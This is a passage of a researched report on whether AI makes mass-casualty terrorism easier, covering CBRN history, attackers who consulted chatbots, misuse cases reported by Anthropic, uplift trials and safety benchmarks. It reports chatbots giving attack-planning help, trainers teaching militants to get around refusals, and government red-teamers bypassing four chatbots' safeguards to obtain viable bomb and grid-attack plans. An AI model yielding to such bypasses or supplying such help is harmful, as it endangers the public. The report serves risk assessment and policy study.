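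Moral restraint hardly explains why the groups that did try to use or build these weapons killed so few people. Bleek saw little sign of it in Aum, whose members went from strangling a man who wanted to leave the cult to attacking whole cities. Bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty, and a Saudi cleric issued a ruling in 2003 that permitted their use against American civilians. But restraint may have stopped many other groups from trying. The four cases can't be used to test that, because they all involve people who had already decided to use or build such weapons.

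A group may also want a weapon without intending to use it at once. Saif al-Adel, al-Qaeda's de facto leader, wrote in 2023 that having weapons of mass destruction was the only way to deter the group's enemies, and that using them would depend on what those enemies did. If he meant this, al-Qaeda might not use such weapons as soon as it had them, but al-Masri wrote that the group wanted tactical nuclear weapons to use on American soil.

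### When guns and bombs are enough

Guns and bombs are more dependable than CBRN weapons, and most attackers know it. *Profit-Minded Suppliers* reports about 16,300 incidents with improvised bombs outside the United States in the year to August 2018, with over 25,000 casualties. It also cites 525 incidents worldwide in which non-state actors used weapons of mass destruction between 1990 and 2016, or about 19 a year. Although the periods differ, the annual number of improvised bomb incidents was more than 800 times as high.

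The American journalist Peter Bergen, who has written about al-Qaeda since the 1990s, made a similar comparison in September 2026. The Pulse gunman had no training from any terrorist group and killed about ten times as many people as Ivins, one of the leading US specialists in biological weapons. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, and the CIA officer who led operations against the network said that the deaths came from the blasts rather than the chlorine.

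This explains the choices of most attackers but not those of Aum, which kept pursuing chemical and biological weapons even after buying assault rifles and the equipment to make its own. A group that wants to kill millions cannot do so with guns. There have been few such groups, which suggests that attempts will be rare, but this does not reduce the harm that one of them could do if it succeeded.

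### What cheap expert advice would change

The explanations lead to different predictions about a world in which anyone can consult an expert adviser, human or AI, at little cost.

| Explanation for the low toll | Prediction if expert advice becomes cheap |
|---|---|
| Lack of tacit knowledge | Success rates rise a lot if the adviser can replace an experienced colleague, and little if it only repeats what is in books |
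| Secrecy and bad management | Small teams gain most, because they need fewer people to trust; a leader who punishes bad news will still get false reports |
| Police and military pressure | Shorter programmes with fewer members are harder to detect, but people still have to obtain materials and do physical work |
| Strategic or moral restraint | Groups that fear a public backlash still hold back; those already seeking mass death try more often |
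| Guns and bombs are enough | Most attackers keep using them, perhaps with better plans |

An invented example shows how much depends on the first row. A group has a 1 in 5 chance of getting the science right, a 1 in 10 chance of acquiring the practical skill and a 1 in 3 chance of avoiding the police, so its overall chance of success is 1 in 150. An adviser who makes the science certain but can't help with practical skill raises this to 1 in 30. One who also raises the chance of acquiring the skill to 1 in 2 raises the overall chance to 1 in 6, and the police become the biggest remaining obstacle.

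Advice would change the nuclear threat least because it cannot supply the material for a bomb. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that this material is the main barrier to building one, and that producing it takes large facilities and specialised equipment. Al-Qaeda paid $1.5 million for material that Harmouch says was genuine uranium but Bergen thinks was very likely radioactive waste. Harmouch believes al-Qaeda might have acquired or built a working nuclear device if the United States had not destroyed its Afghan sanctuary and won Pakistan's help. Even then, the group would have needed weapons-grade material or a finished bomb.

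Bergen argues that the fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction was exaggerated after 2001 but is reasonable now. The anthrax letters and al-Qaeda's contacts with nuclear scientists alarmed President Bush and his advisers. Their fear that Iraq might give terrorists such weapons helped lead the United States to war in 2003, though Iraq had none. Bergen thinks officials would have been more sceptical about al-Qaeda if they had known more about Aum's failures.

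Bergen believes AI and synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological systems, may now lower the barriers that defeated these groups. In August 2026 Stanford scientists announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, which were harmless to people. Two months earlier, leaders of AI companies had warned that some models outperformed virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. Bergen takes such warnings more seriously because they come from the industry and not from politicians. The executives know their own systems better than the Bush administration knew Iraq, but they have a commercial interest in making the systems sound powerful.

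Bergen also notes that terrorists are often well educated. In a study of five major anti-Western attacks, he and a colleague found that all the masterminds had university degrees and that more than half of the 79 terrorists had attended university. This supports his argument less than it seems to, because Aum had scientists too. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) stressed that the group failed despite impressive resources, dedicated people and strong motivation. If educated terrorists have so often failed, an AI model that teaches them more may not make much difference.

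AI could make a large difference if it also helps attackers understand why their work keeps failing, as an experienced supervisor would. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted this in a January 2024 podcast from George Mason University, arguing that new tools, including AI, create new problems that take new expertise to solve. AI models have become far more capable since then, but her objection is still a good reason to judge them by what novices can do in a laboratory with their help, which researchers have begun to test, as well as by how well they answer questions.

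## How have violent groups and individuals used AI so far?

Violent groups and individuals have used AI mainly to make propaganda and plan conventional attacks, and less often to develop weapons or break into computer systems. Some people have killed others after consulting chatbots. But no evidence made public by early December 2026 shows that AI enabled an attack to kill hundreds of people when it would otherwise have failed or killed only a few.

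Tech Against Terrorism, the London non-profit that published *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), tracks public cases in which AI helped with the practical side of terrorism or mass violence. By July 2026 it had found more than 30, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. AI did not necessarily cause those deaths. Many people now use chatbots to look things up, so some attackers will have used one even if it gave them no advantage.

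The number of violent plots involving AI can rise simply because more people use chatbots. If a country has 40 plots a year and plotters are as likely as anyone else to use chatbots, an increase in use from 10 to 50 per cent of people would raise the number of plots involving AI from 4 to 20, even if the country became no more dangerous. To show that AI changed an outcome, investigators would need evidence that the attacker would have failed, given up or done less harm without it.

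### Propaganda

Islamic State supporters began experimenting with AI-generated images around 2023, according to the terrorism analysts Broekaert and Clarke in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*. After the group attacked a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated an AI-generated news bulletin about the attack. Other supporters argued over whether believers could use tools that unbelievers had built. Later videos blurred the artificial newsreader's face, apparently to respect a religious ban on imitating living beings.

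In June 2025 the group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan published a magazine article calling the use of AI a personal religious duty. The publishers soon retracted that claim, but they left the rest of the article up and printed more advice in the next issue. Broekaert and Clarke found the advice shallow. Most of it was about privacy, and one suggestion was to ask a chatbot for ideas for a business selling modest clothing.

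Extremists have produced a lot of AI-generated content. In CTC Sentinel (April 2026), a journal of the US military academy at West Point, the political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage cites a study of more than 5,000 pieces of it. Researchers in another study examined 286 pro-Islamic State images and judged that 22 per cent were designed to get past automated moderation.

It is much harder to tell whether the material changes what people do. Less than three hours after a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, an X account posted an AI-generated image of men with knives outside Parliament. It drew about 900,000 views, according to the British research centre CREST, and riots followed within days. But people were also spreading false rumours about the killer's identity, which didn't require AI, so the number of views doesn't measure how much the image contributed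 to the riots.

### Attackers who consulted chatbots

On 1 January 2025 a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He was the only person who died. Logs showed that he had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and on evading the police, according to the security industry association ASIS International. The logs are good evidence of what he asked, but not of how much the answers helped him. He was a serving special forces soldier, so he had more relevant training than most attackers.

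In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing only himself. According to My Privacy Blog (2025), federal authorities said records from an AI chat program showed him researching powerful explosives. Prosecutors accused a second man of supplying him with chemicals, which a chatbot could not have done. The AI may have saved Bartkus time or improved his bomb, but the public evidence does not show that he needed it.

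The bombing in Delhi in November 2025 killed more people. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) links it to an al-Qaeda-aligned cell that had researched bomb-making with ChatGPT. Indian investigators reportedly alleged that the main accused had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an improvised rocket, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 CSIS brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian. But the fatal explosion came from a car, so this research may have had little to do with the deaths.

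Other attackers used methods that required almost no technical knowledge. A 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates in May 2025. If the chatbot mattered, it probably helped him stay committed to the idea. Emily Klein, who studies online extremism, told DW that a chatbot can validate people's grievances and encourage them towards something they already believe (*Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, 2026). That would affect how often people attempt attacks more than how often the attempts succeed.

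The family of a child badly wounded in the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, is suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The family claims that the chatbot gave the 18-year-old attacker "information, guidance, and assistance". No court has yet ruled on that claim. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Killer Apps* reports that OpenAI staff had flagged the attacker's account for signs of possible violence, and that the company had banned it months before the shooting without telling the police. Much as with the FBI's Phoenix memo of 2001, someone noticed a warning sign, but the information did not reach people who could have investigated. Nobody knows whether alerting the police would have prevented the shooting.

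In several cases the police intervened before any attack took place. In August 2026 they arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack with an extremist motive, and alleged that he had used AI in the "potential planning". They have released too few details to judge whether the AI helped. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1625*, French investigators said the suspect in a foiled plot against the Louvre and Jewish targets in Paris had asked ChatGPT about building explosive devices and the damage they would do.

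In *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank in The Hague, identifies at least eleven such plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. These cases establish that plotters use chatbots, but there are too few to tell whether plotters who use them are more likely to succeed.

### Boko Haram's AI units

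The best evidence about an organised group comes from a study of the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram, published in July 2026 by Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members said that both of the movement's main factions had set up specialist AI units. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves. They passed questions to commanders or the unit, which consulted a chatbot and sent back the answer.

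The former members said that foreign jihadists, some linked to the Islamic State, came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. One session reportedly had 30 to 50 participants. The trainers supplied laptops, helped set up accounts and advised on getting around refusals.

Interviewees said the factions used AI to identify captured equipment, fix weapons, make bombs more powerful and review attacks. One recalled sending 200 fighters into battle and losing 60, and said AI had helped the group learn that 20 were sometimes enough. This is plausible, but the group had good reason to change its tactics after losing 60 fighters, even without AI.

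Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Her interviewees, who included former commanders and fighters, could describe how their factions used AI but were less able to separate its effect from that of experience, new weapons or outside trainers. Most of the use they described dates from 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved since then, ASIS International reports. The models have also become much more capable.

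The existence of the units may matter more than any single answer from a chatbot. Broekaert and Clarke describe how the quality of the Islamic State's car bombs fell when the group lost many of its engineers in the battle for Mosul. A group that can put the same questions to an AI model depends less on keeping particular people alive. But the model would preserve only part of what an engineer knows, because much of the skill is tacit.

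The group's use of AI has remained conventional so far, although some former members said they were open to mass-casualty weapons.

### Weapons development

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report by Anthropic on accounts it had banned, describes more technical work. A cell in northern Yemen, much of which the Houthi movement controls, used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. The cell was also working on a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code.

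The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, since within hours its members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. Its safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all, and by the time it banned them, they had built simulation tools that did not depend on Claude.

This is stronger evidence than a few questions about explosives, because the users kept returning and tested what they had built. But they already had the hardware and relevant expertise, and Claude did work that the cell would otherwise have had to recruit people to do. The case does not show that Claude can turn beginners into rocket engineers, and it is a poor guide to what a small group without territory or workshops could do.

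Anthropic also described five cases of biological research that could be used for medicine or weapons. The users were working scientists, several of them in state-backed programmes. The company does not assert that they intended harm, so the cases are not examples of attempted bioterrorism. In one case, Anthropic judged that its older models had provided mainly clerical help. The cases are evidence that intent is hard to infer from a conversation, since a scientist working on a treatment may ask much the same questions as one working on a weapon.

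### Could AI-assisted cyberattacks kill many people?

AI has made the clearest difference so far in cyberattacks. Anthropic reports that in spring 2026 a single French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist stole about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign platform alone. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic concludes that individuals can now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

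Government agencies have also warned about cyberattacks that use AI. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

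Neither warning is evidence of mass casualties. To kill many people, a cyberattack would have to cause either a long outage of a service they need to survive or a dangerous failure of industrial equipment. Both are possible in principle. In 2024 a ransomware attack on a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals delayed a patient's results, and the hospital trust later found that the delay had contributed to the patient's death. In 2017 intruders whom the United States later linked to a Russian government institute reached the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The plant shut down and nobody was hurt.

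These cases show that hacking can contribute to a death and can reach equipment that prevents disasters. But only one person died in the first, and a state was apparently behind the second. No terrorist organisation is known to have carried out a destructive cyberattack, although President Obama warned in 2009 that al-Qaeda wanted to.

Such attacks are probably rare as much for lack of intent as for lack of capability. Most criminals want money, and a disaster would bring far more police attention than a ransom demand. After breaking into an energy company, the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could control the current in customers' home car chargers, but they were extortionists, and Anthropic does not report that they hurt anyone. People who want to kill have usually found it easier to use guns and bombs.

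AI could change this by giving people who want to kill some of the skills that mostly only states and criminals have had. They would still need to understand the physical system they were attacking, get past its manual controls and backups, and keep the operators from restoring it. Most of the documented cases involve breaking into an office network and stealing records, which is weak evidence that an attacker could do all that. This route to hundreds of deaths is therefore plausible but undemonstrated, and the attempt rate is the least-known term in the formula.

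### What the evidence leaves out

Each kind of evidence about AI misuse has a different blind spot.

| Evidence | What it is good at showing | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' reports | What users asked, and what the model answered or refused | Other companies' models, and what users did offline |
| Police and court records | AI use alongside the rest of a plot | Plots that nobody discovered, and details the authorities withhold |
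| Monitoring of online channels | Propaganda and shared tips | Private planning |
| Interviews with former members | How a group organised its use of AI | How much AI helped, and what the group does now |

Until recently, most of what analysts knew about jihadist groups' use of AI came from forums and messaging channels, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). This misled them into thinking the groups used AI mainly for propaganda, because groups publish their propaganda but hide their attack plans. Juelich could correct that impression because she had spent almost a decade building trust with people who had been in the camps.

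AI companies can observe only their own users' activity. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, but it cannot count the people who used other companies' models instead. One platform for biologists switched to a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says that its examples "aren't typical misuse". It reports no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, but it may have missed some.

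Police records over-represent foiled plots, because an arrest gives investigators a living suspect, a phone and often a full chat history, and gives the authorities a success to announce. Plotters who type their plans into a commercial chatbot may also be less careful than those who don't. The public record therefore probably contains too many careless amateurs, which makes AI look less useful to attackers than it is. It also includes people who might never have attacked anyone, which inflates the apparent number of AI-assisted attacks.

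The largest gap in the evidence concerns open-weight models. A group can download one, remove its safeguards and run it on its own computer, where no company can see the conversation. Investigators may find traces if they seize the computer, but otherwise they will probably never know that the group used AI. Suppose 100 plotters use commercial chatbots and another 100 use models on their own computers. If investigators detect AI use by 60 of the first group and 10 of the second, about 86 per cent of known cases will involve commercial chatbots, even though both groups are the same size. Most known cases do involve famous products such as ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence about what careful attackers use.

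### Gradual gains or a change in kind?

Sceptics expect AI to make terrorists somewhat more efficient without transforming what they do, mainly because terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to use. A failed experiment can waste scarce money, expose a network or kill the people conducting it. After 2001, political leaders warned about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but many attackers turned to knives and vehicles.

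CSIS takes this view and predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Guns and several kinds of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks over the past decade. A chatbot can organise information, but it cannot supply trust, money or experience, or keep an attacker calm. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect less skilled attackers to become modestly more competent. They worry more about people who want mass death for its own sake, who have no supporters to alienate.

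Broekaert and Clarke similarly think AI makes the worst cases more severe but the likely ones only moderately more severe. They write that violent groups usually begin with clumsy experiments when they adopt a technology, then refine their methods, then sharply increase their effective use of it, and finally enter a contest with the authorities. If this pattern holds, the poor advice in a jihadist magazine in 2025 is weak evidence of what the same movement will be able to do in 2030.

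Gradual gains also compound. If AI raised the attempt rate, success rate and severity of attacks by 20 per cent each, expected harm would rise by 73 per cent, even though each attack would look much like earlier ones.

Those who see a change in kind emphasise that a chatbot can respond to the user. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, concedes that a determined person can eventually find most information elsewhere, but he told DW that finding a bomb-making manual is different from having "a bomb-making coach". A coach can explain why something failed, which is the kind of help that Aum Shinrikyo's biologists lacked. Juelich likewise argues that analysts have underestimated both how much terrorist groups use AI and what they use it for.

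Her findings are evidence against the claim that jihadists use AI mostly for propaganda. They are much weaker evidence against the prediction of gradual gains, since stronger bombs and better-planned raids are improvements to what Boko Haram already did. The strongest evidence for a change in kind comes from cyberattacks, where individuals with AI have done work that used to take a team. It is uncertain how far this applies to physical attacks, in which people still have to obtain materials and handle them safely.

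Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that he expects many more attacks to involve AI but doubts that AI will make attacks more numerous or more successful. If he is right, chat logs will turn up in a growing share of cases while death tolls stay roughly the same. If Hadley is right, lone attackers should start to succeed with methods that untrained people used to fail at. The few dozen public cases so far fit Dass's prediction better, but they mostly involve older models and the attackers who were easiest to find.

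Veilleux-Lepage thinks this debate is too narrow. He argues in CTC Sentinel that AI may also give people new reasons for violence, by taking their jobs, extending state surveillance or making harmful decisions for which no person seems responsible. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, after writing that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Four days earlier, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data centre, and left a note opposing such centres.

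Both attacks targeted particular people rather than crowds, and nobody died in either. Veilleux-Lepage presents his argument as a theory and does not predict how often such violence will happen. If he is right, AI could lead people to attempt more attacks even if every chatbot refused every dangerous question. He also warns about insiders, such as workers displaced by automation and AI researchers who have come to see their work as wrong. Some of them would already have the expertise and access that other attackers lack, as did the government scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters.

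## How is it tested whether AI makes a catastrophic attack easier?

Researchers ask AI models hard scientific questions, ask them for harmful help, have specialists search for dangerous answers, and compare people who have AI with people who don't. The results are mixed. AI models now answer many questions about laboratory biology better than specialists, and in spring 2026 government testers obtained attack plans from four leading chatbots. But in the largest published laboratory trial, beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the work than beginners without it.

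Nobody can ethically let people attempt a real attack to see whether AI helps, so every test measures a substitute.

| Test | What the testers do | What they can learn | What they can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark | Give an AI model hard questions with known answers | Whether the model knows what a specialist knows | Whether a person could put the answers to use |
| Harmful requests | Ask for the kind of help an attacker would want | Whether the safeguards hold | Whether the help adds anything to what is public |
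| Expert red teaming | Have specialists question the model at length and judge its answers | Whether a dangerous answer is possible | How often ordinary users would get one |
| Randomised trial | Give AI to some people, chosen at random, and not to others | How much AI helps those people with those tasks | How much a newer model would help, or how much other people would gain |

### Uplift as a difference between groups

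Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do harm that a tool gives over what they could do without it. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing two groups on a harmless task:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

If 15 of 100 people succeed with AI and 5 of 100 without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Many researchers instead report the ratio of the two success rates, which here is 3. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so any difference in their success rates comes from either the AI or chance.

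The group without AI can normally use the internet, so even an AI model that gives flawless answers provides no uplift if people with a search engine would have done just as well.

Small trials can easily miss a large effect. Suppose AI triples the success rate, from 5 to 15 per cent, and a trial has ten people in each group. There is a 60 per cent chance that nobody succeeds without AI (0.95 to the power of 10) and a 20 per cent chance that nobody succeeds with it (0.85 to the power of 10). Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. Here that would take something like four successes with AI and none without. Such a result would occur only about 3 per cent of the time, so the trial would nearly always miss the effect.

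Testing is even harder when attacks rarely succeed. If AI raised the success rate of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the expected harm would triple, but no affordable trial could detect the change. Researchers therefore test easier tasks and then have to argue about what the results mean for harder ones.

The best-known early trials are now mostly of historical interest. In 2024 RAND had 15 small teams plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using an AI model from summer 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 64 per cent of the time.

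OpenAI ran a similar study in 2024 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Today's models are far more capable, but the study still raises the possibility that specialists gain more from AI than beginners do, though most later trials have tested beginners.

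### What AI models know

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about laboratory work with viruses, like those a student might ask an experienced colleague. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

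The experts themselves averaged a surprisingly low 21.1 per cent on the questions that don't require images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the tests of a new AI model. Strict marking may partly explain this. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and a correct answer has to pick out every true one (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026).

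When a question is marked right only if all five of its statements are judged correctly, a moderate advantage in knowledge can look much larger in the scores. Someone who judges each statement correctly 75 per cent of the time will get the whole question right 24 per cent of the time (0.75 to the power of 5). At 90 per cent per statement, the figure is 59 per cent.

A more serious limitation is that a benchmark tests the model and not the person using it. A specialist knows what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, but a beginner often can't do either.

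Some newer benchmarks test whether a model can carry out tasks in addition to answering questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents tasks that combine biology and software, and leading models match or exceed human experts on it. In a separate laboratory test, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a robot, which then joined pieces of DNA. A robot could replace some of the manual skill that beginners lack. But one success at a routine procedure is weak evidence that AI could run a whole project, and an attacker would still need the robot.

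### Plans and problems on a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading AI models from mid-2025, while others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, beginners with AI did better than the experts. This comparison may overstate the beginners' advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI.

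The AI models often scored higher alone than the beginners using them did. People sometimes failed to get the best answer out of a model, or got it and then made it worse. They should make these mistakes less often as they get used to working with AI, so the measured uplift may understate what practised users could achieve. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards.

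Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, studied how people plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They recruited people with a little relevant education but no real expertise, and assigned each a fictional attacker's life story, a weapon and a target. Participants then planned the remaining steps. Some used only the internet, some used an unreleased AI model from the start, and others wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI the next day.

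Specialists judged each plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of causing at least 100 casualties without knowing which group had written it. The model sometimes gave instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but the researchers confirmed a meaningful improvement in the plans only for radiological weapons. Testers need a comparison group because specialists who had read only its answers might have concluded that the model was dangerous in several areas.

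A better plan does not give an attacker radioactive material. Amazon was also testing its own model before release, so other models, or the same one after changes, might have produced different results.

Specialists seem to benefit from AI too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published account of the model's abilities and safety tests, reports a 2026 trial in which biologists with doctorates planned how to carry out a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, although the graders did not consider even the best plan fully workable. A gain among specialists is more worrying than a similar gain among beginners, because specialists are more likely to notice and fix the remaining mistakes.

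### Beginners in a laboratory

Laboratory experiments can test whether AI helps people acquire tacit knowledge. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done biological laboratory work. Three of the five with ChatGPT completed a common, harmless procedure on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

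This apparent threefold uplift could be due to chance, which would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 26 per cent of the time if AI made no difference. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. The researchers presented the study as a pilot and argued that observing where people go wrong is more useful than seeking statistical significance. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

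The largest trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in summer 2025 and involved 153 people with little or no laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Half could use the latest large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally detect and block dangerous requests.

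The main measure of success was whether a person completed three specific tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of these rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

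The trial was large for its kind but still too small, because so few people in either group finished. If AI had raised the true success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had a 36 per cent chance of detecting the increase. For a rise to about 17 per cent, the chance would have been 73 per cent. A 90 per cent chance of detecting the smaller rise would have required roughly 900 people.

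Other results suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. On one task, growing cells, 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

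The gains did not multiply across tasks the way they did in the earlier example of a tool that helps a little with every step. Three tasks at 1.4 each would give an increase by a factor of about 2.7, but the same statistical model put the increase for completing all three main tasks at only 1.32, also with a wide range.

Participants' habits help to explain why the AI models' excellent benchmark scores did not lead to equally good laboratory work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show good technique. Forty per cent of those with AI never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. The AI models also often gave wrong answers on the task that required choosing particular pieces of DNA, and beginners had trouble spotting the errors.

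The trial could overstate or understate the help a real attacker would get. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, and they did not have to obtain materials secretly or combine the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks, while a determined group might persist for years. They also could not study at home and used models that are now well behind the best.

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the randomised controlled trial (RCT), argues in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that nobody yet knows in which direction such trials err. He wants new trials about every six months and recommends starting pilot studies of how much AI helps experts. Both proposals are sensible. The report on the summer 2025 trial appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer models.

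### What experts expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results of the Cambridge trial came out: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). On average, they expected 12 per cent of participants to complete the main tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. Both estimates were too high, and AI did not double the completion rate as they had expected.

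This is a reason to discount experts' estimates of uplift, but not to ignore them. The experts were wrong about particular models used by particular beginners, and the trial was too small to rule out a doubling. They were more clearly wrong about how hard the work was. If specialists forget how difficult their skills were to learn, they may overestimate both what beginners can do and how much beginners will gain from good advice.

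In a separate 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely people were to cause an epidemic, deliberately or by accident, that kills more than 100,000. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent a year, or 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Over a decade, those chances add up to about 3 and 14 per cent.

Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but tests showed that it already had in 2025. Taken literally, their answers imply that the danger has already risen fivefold. But they were using a benchmark score as a sign of what people could do with AI, and the Cambridge trial later showed that such scores are a poor guide to what beginners can do with it in a laboratory. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders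 would bring the risk down to 0.4 per cent.

### Asking for harmful help

Other testers check whether AI companies' safeguards work. Tech Against Terrorism published a benchmark for this in July 2026. It put simple, single questions to 27 leading models, and about a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help. Open-weight models with their safety controls removed complied with almost every request.

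In October the group published results from testing more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that a plotter might make. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed. Some of the requests openly stated a violent purpose, so recognizing that they should be refused did not require guessing the user's intentions.

A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100, or if it gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. A model could therefore fail even if it refused nearly all harmful requests. For example, a model that gives such an answer to only 1 in 200 relevant questions has a 78 per cent chance of failing a test that includes 300 of them (1 − 0.995 to the power of 300). This strictness is reasonable, because an attacker can keep asking and needs only one good answer.

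The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, did something closer to red teaming. In spring 2026 its staff secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports in a summary released that November. In less than 12 hours each, two of the chatbots produced plans for a vehicle bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced plans for attacks on the electricity grid meant to cause economic damage.

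All four chatbots refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO staff got around these safeguards with common techniques. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The experts confirmed that the bombs would explode and the grid attacks would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

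One company later reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and said that its AI had refused about a third and redirected another third towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that his staff had still got what they wanted. Both statements can be true, because repeated refusals don't stop someone patient enough to keep trying, though they may discourage an impulsive person or alert the company.

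GAO tested each chatbot once and used two scenarios across the four, so its results can't be used to rank them. Anthropic objected to the comparison between models. All four companies said their products had improved since the spring, which is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it without another test.

### The objection that the information was already public

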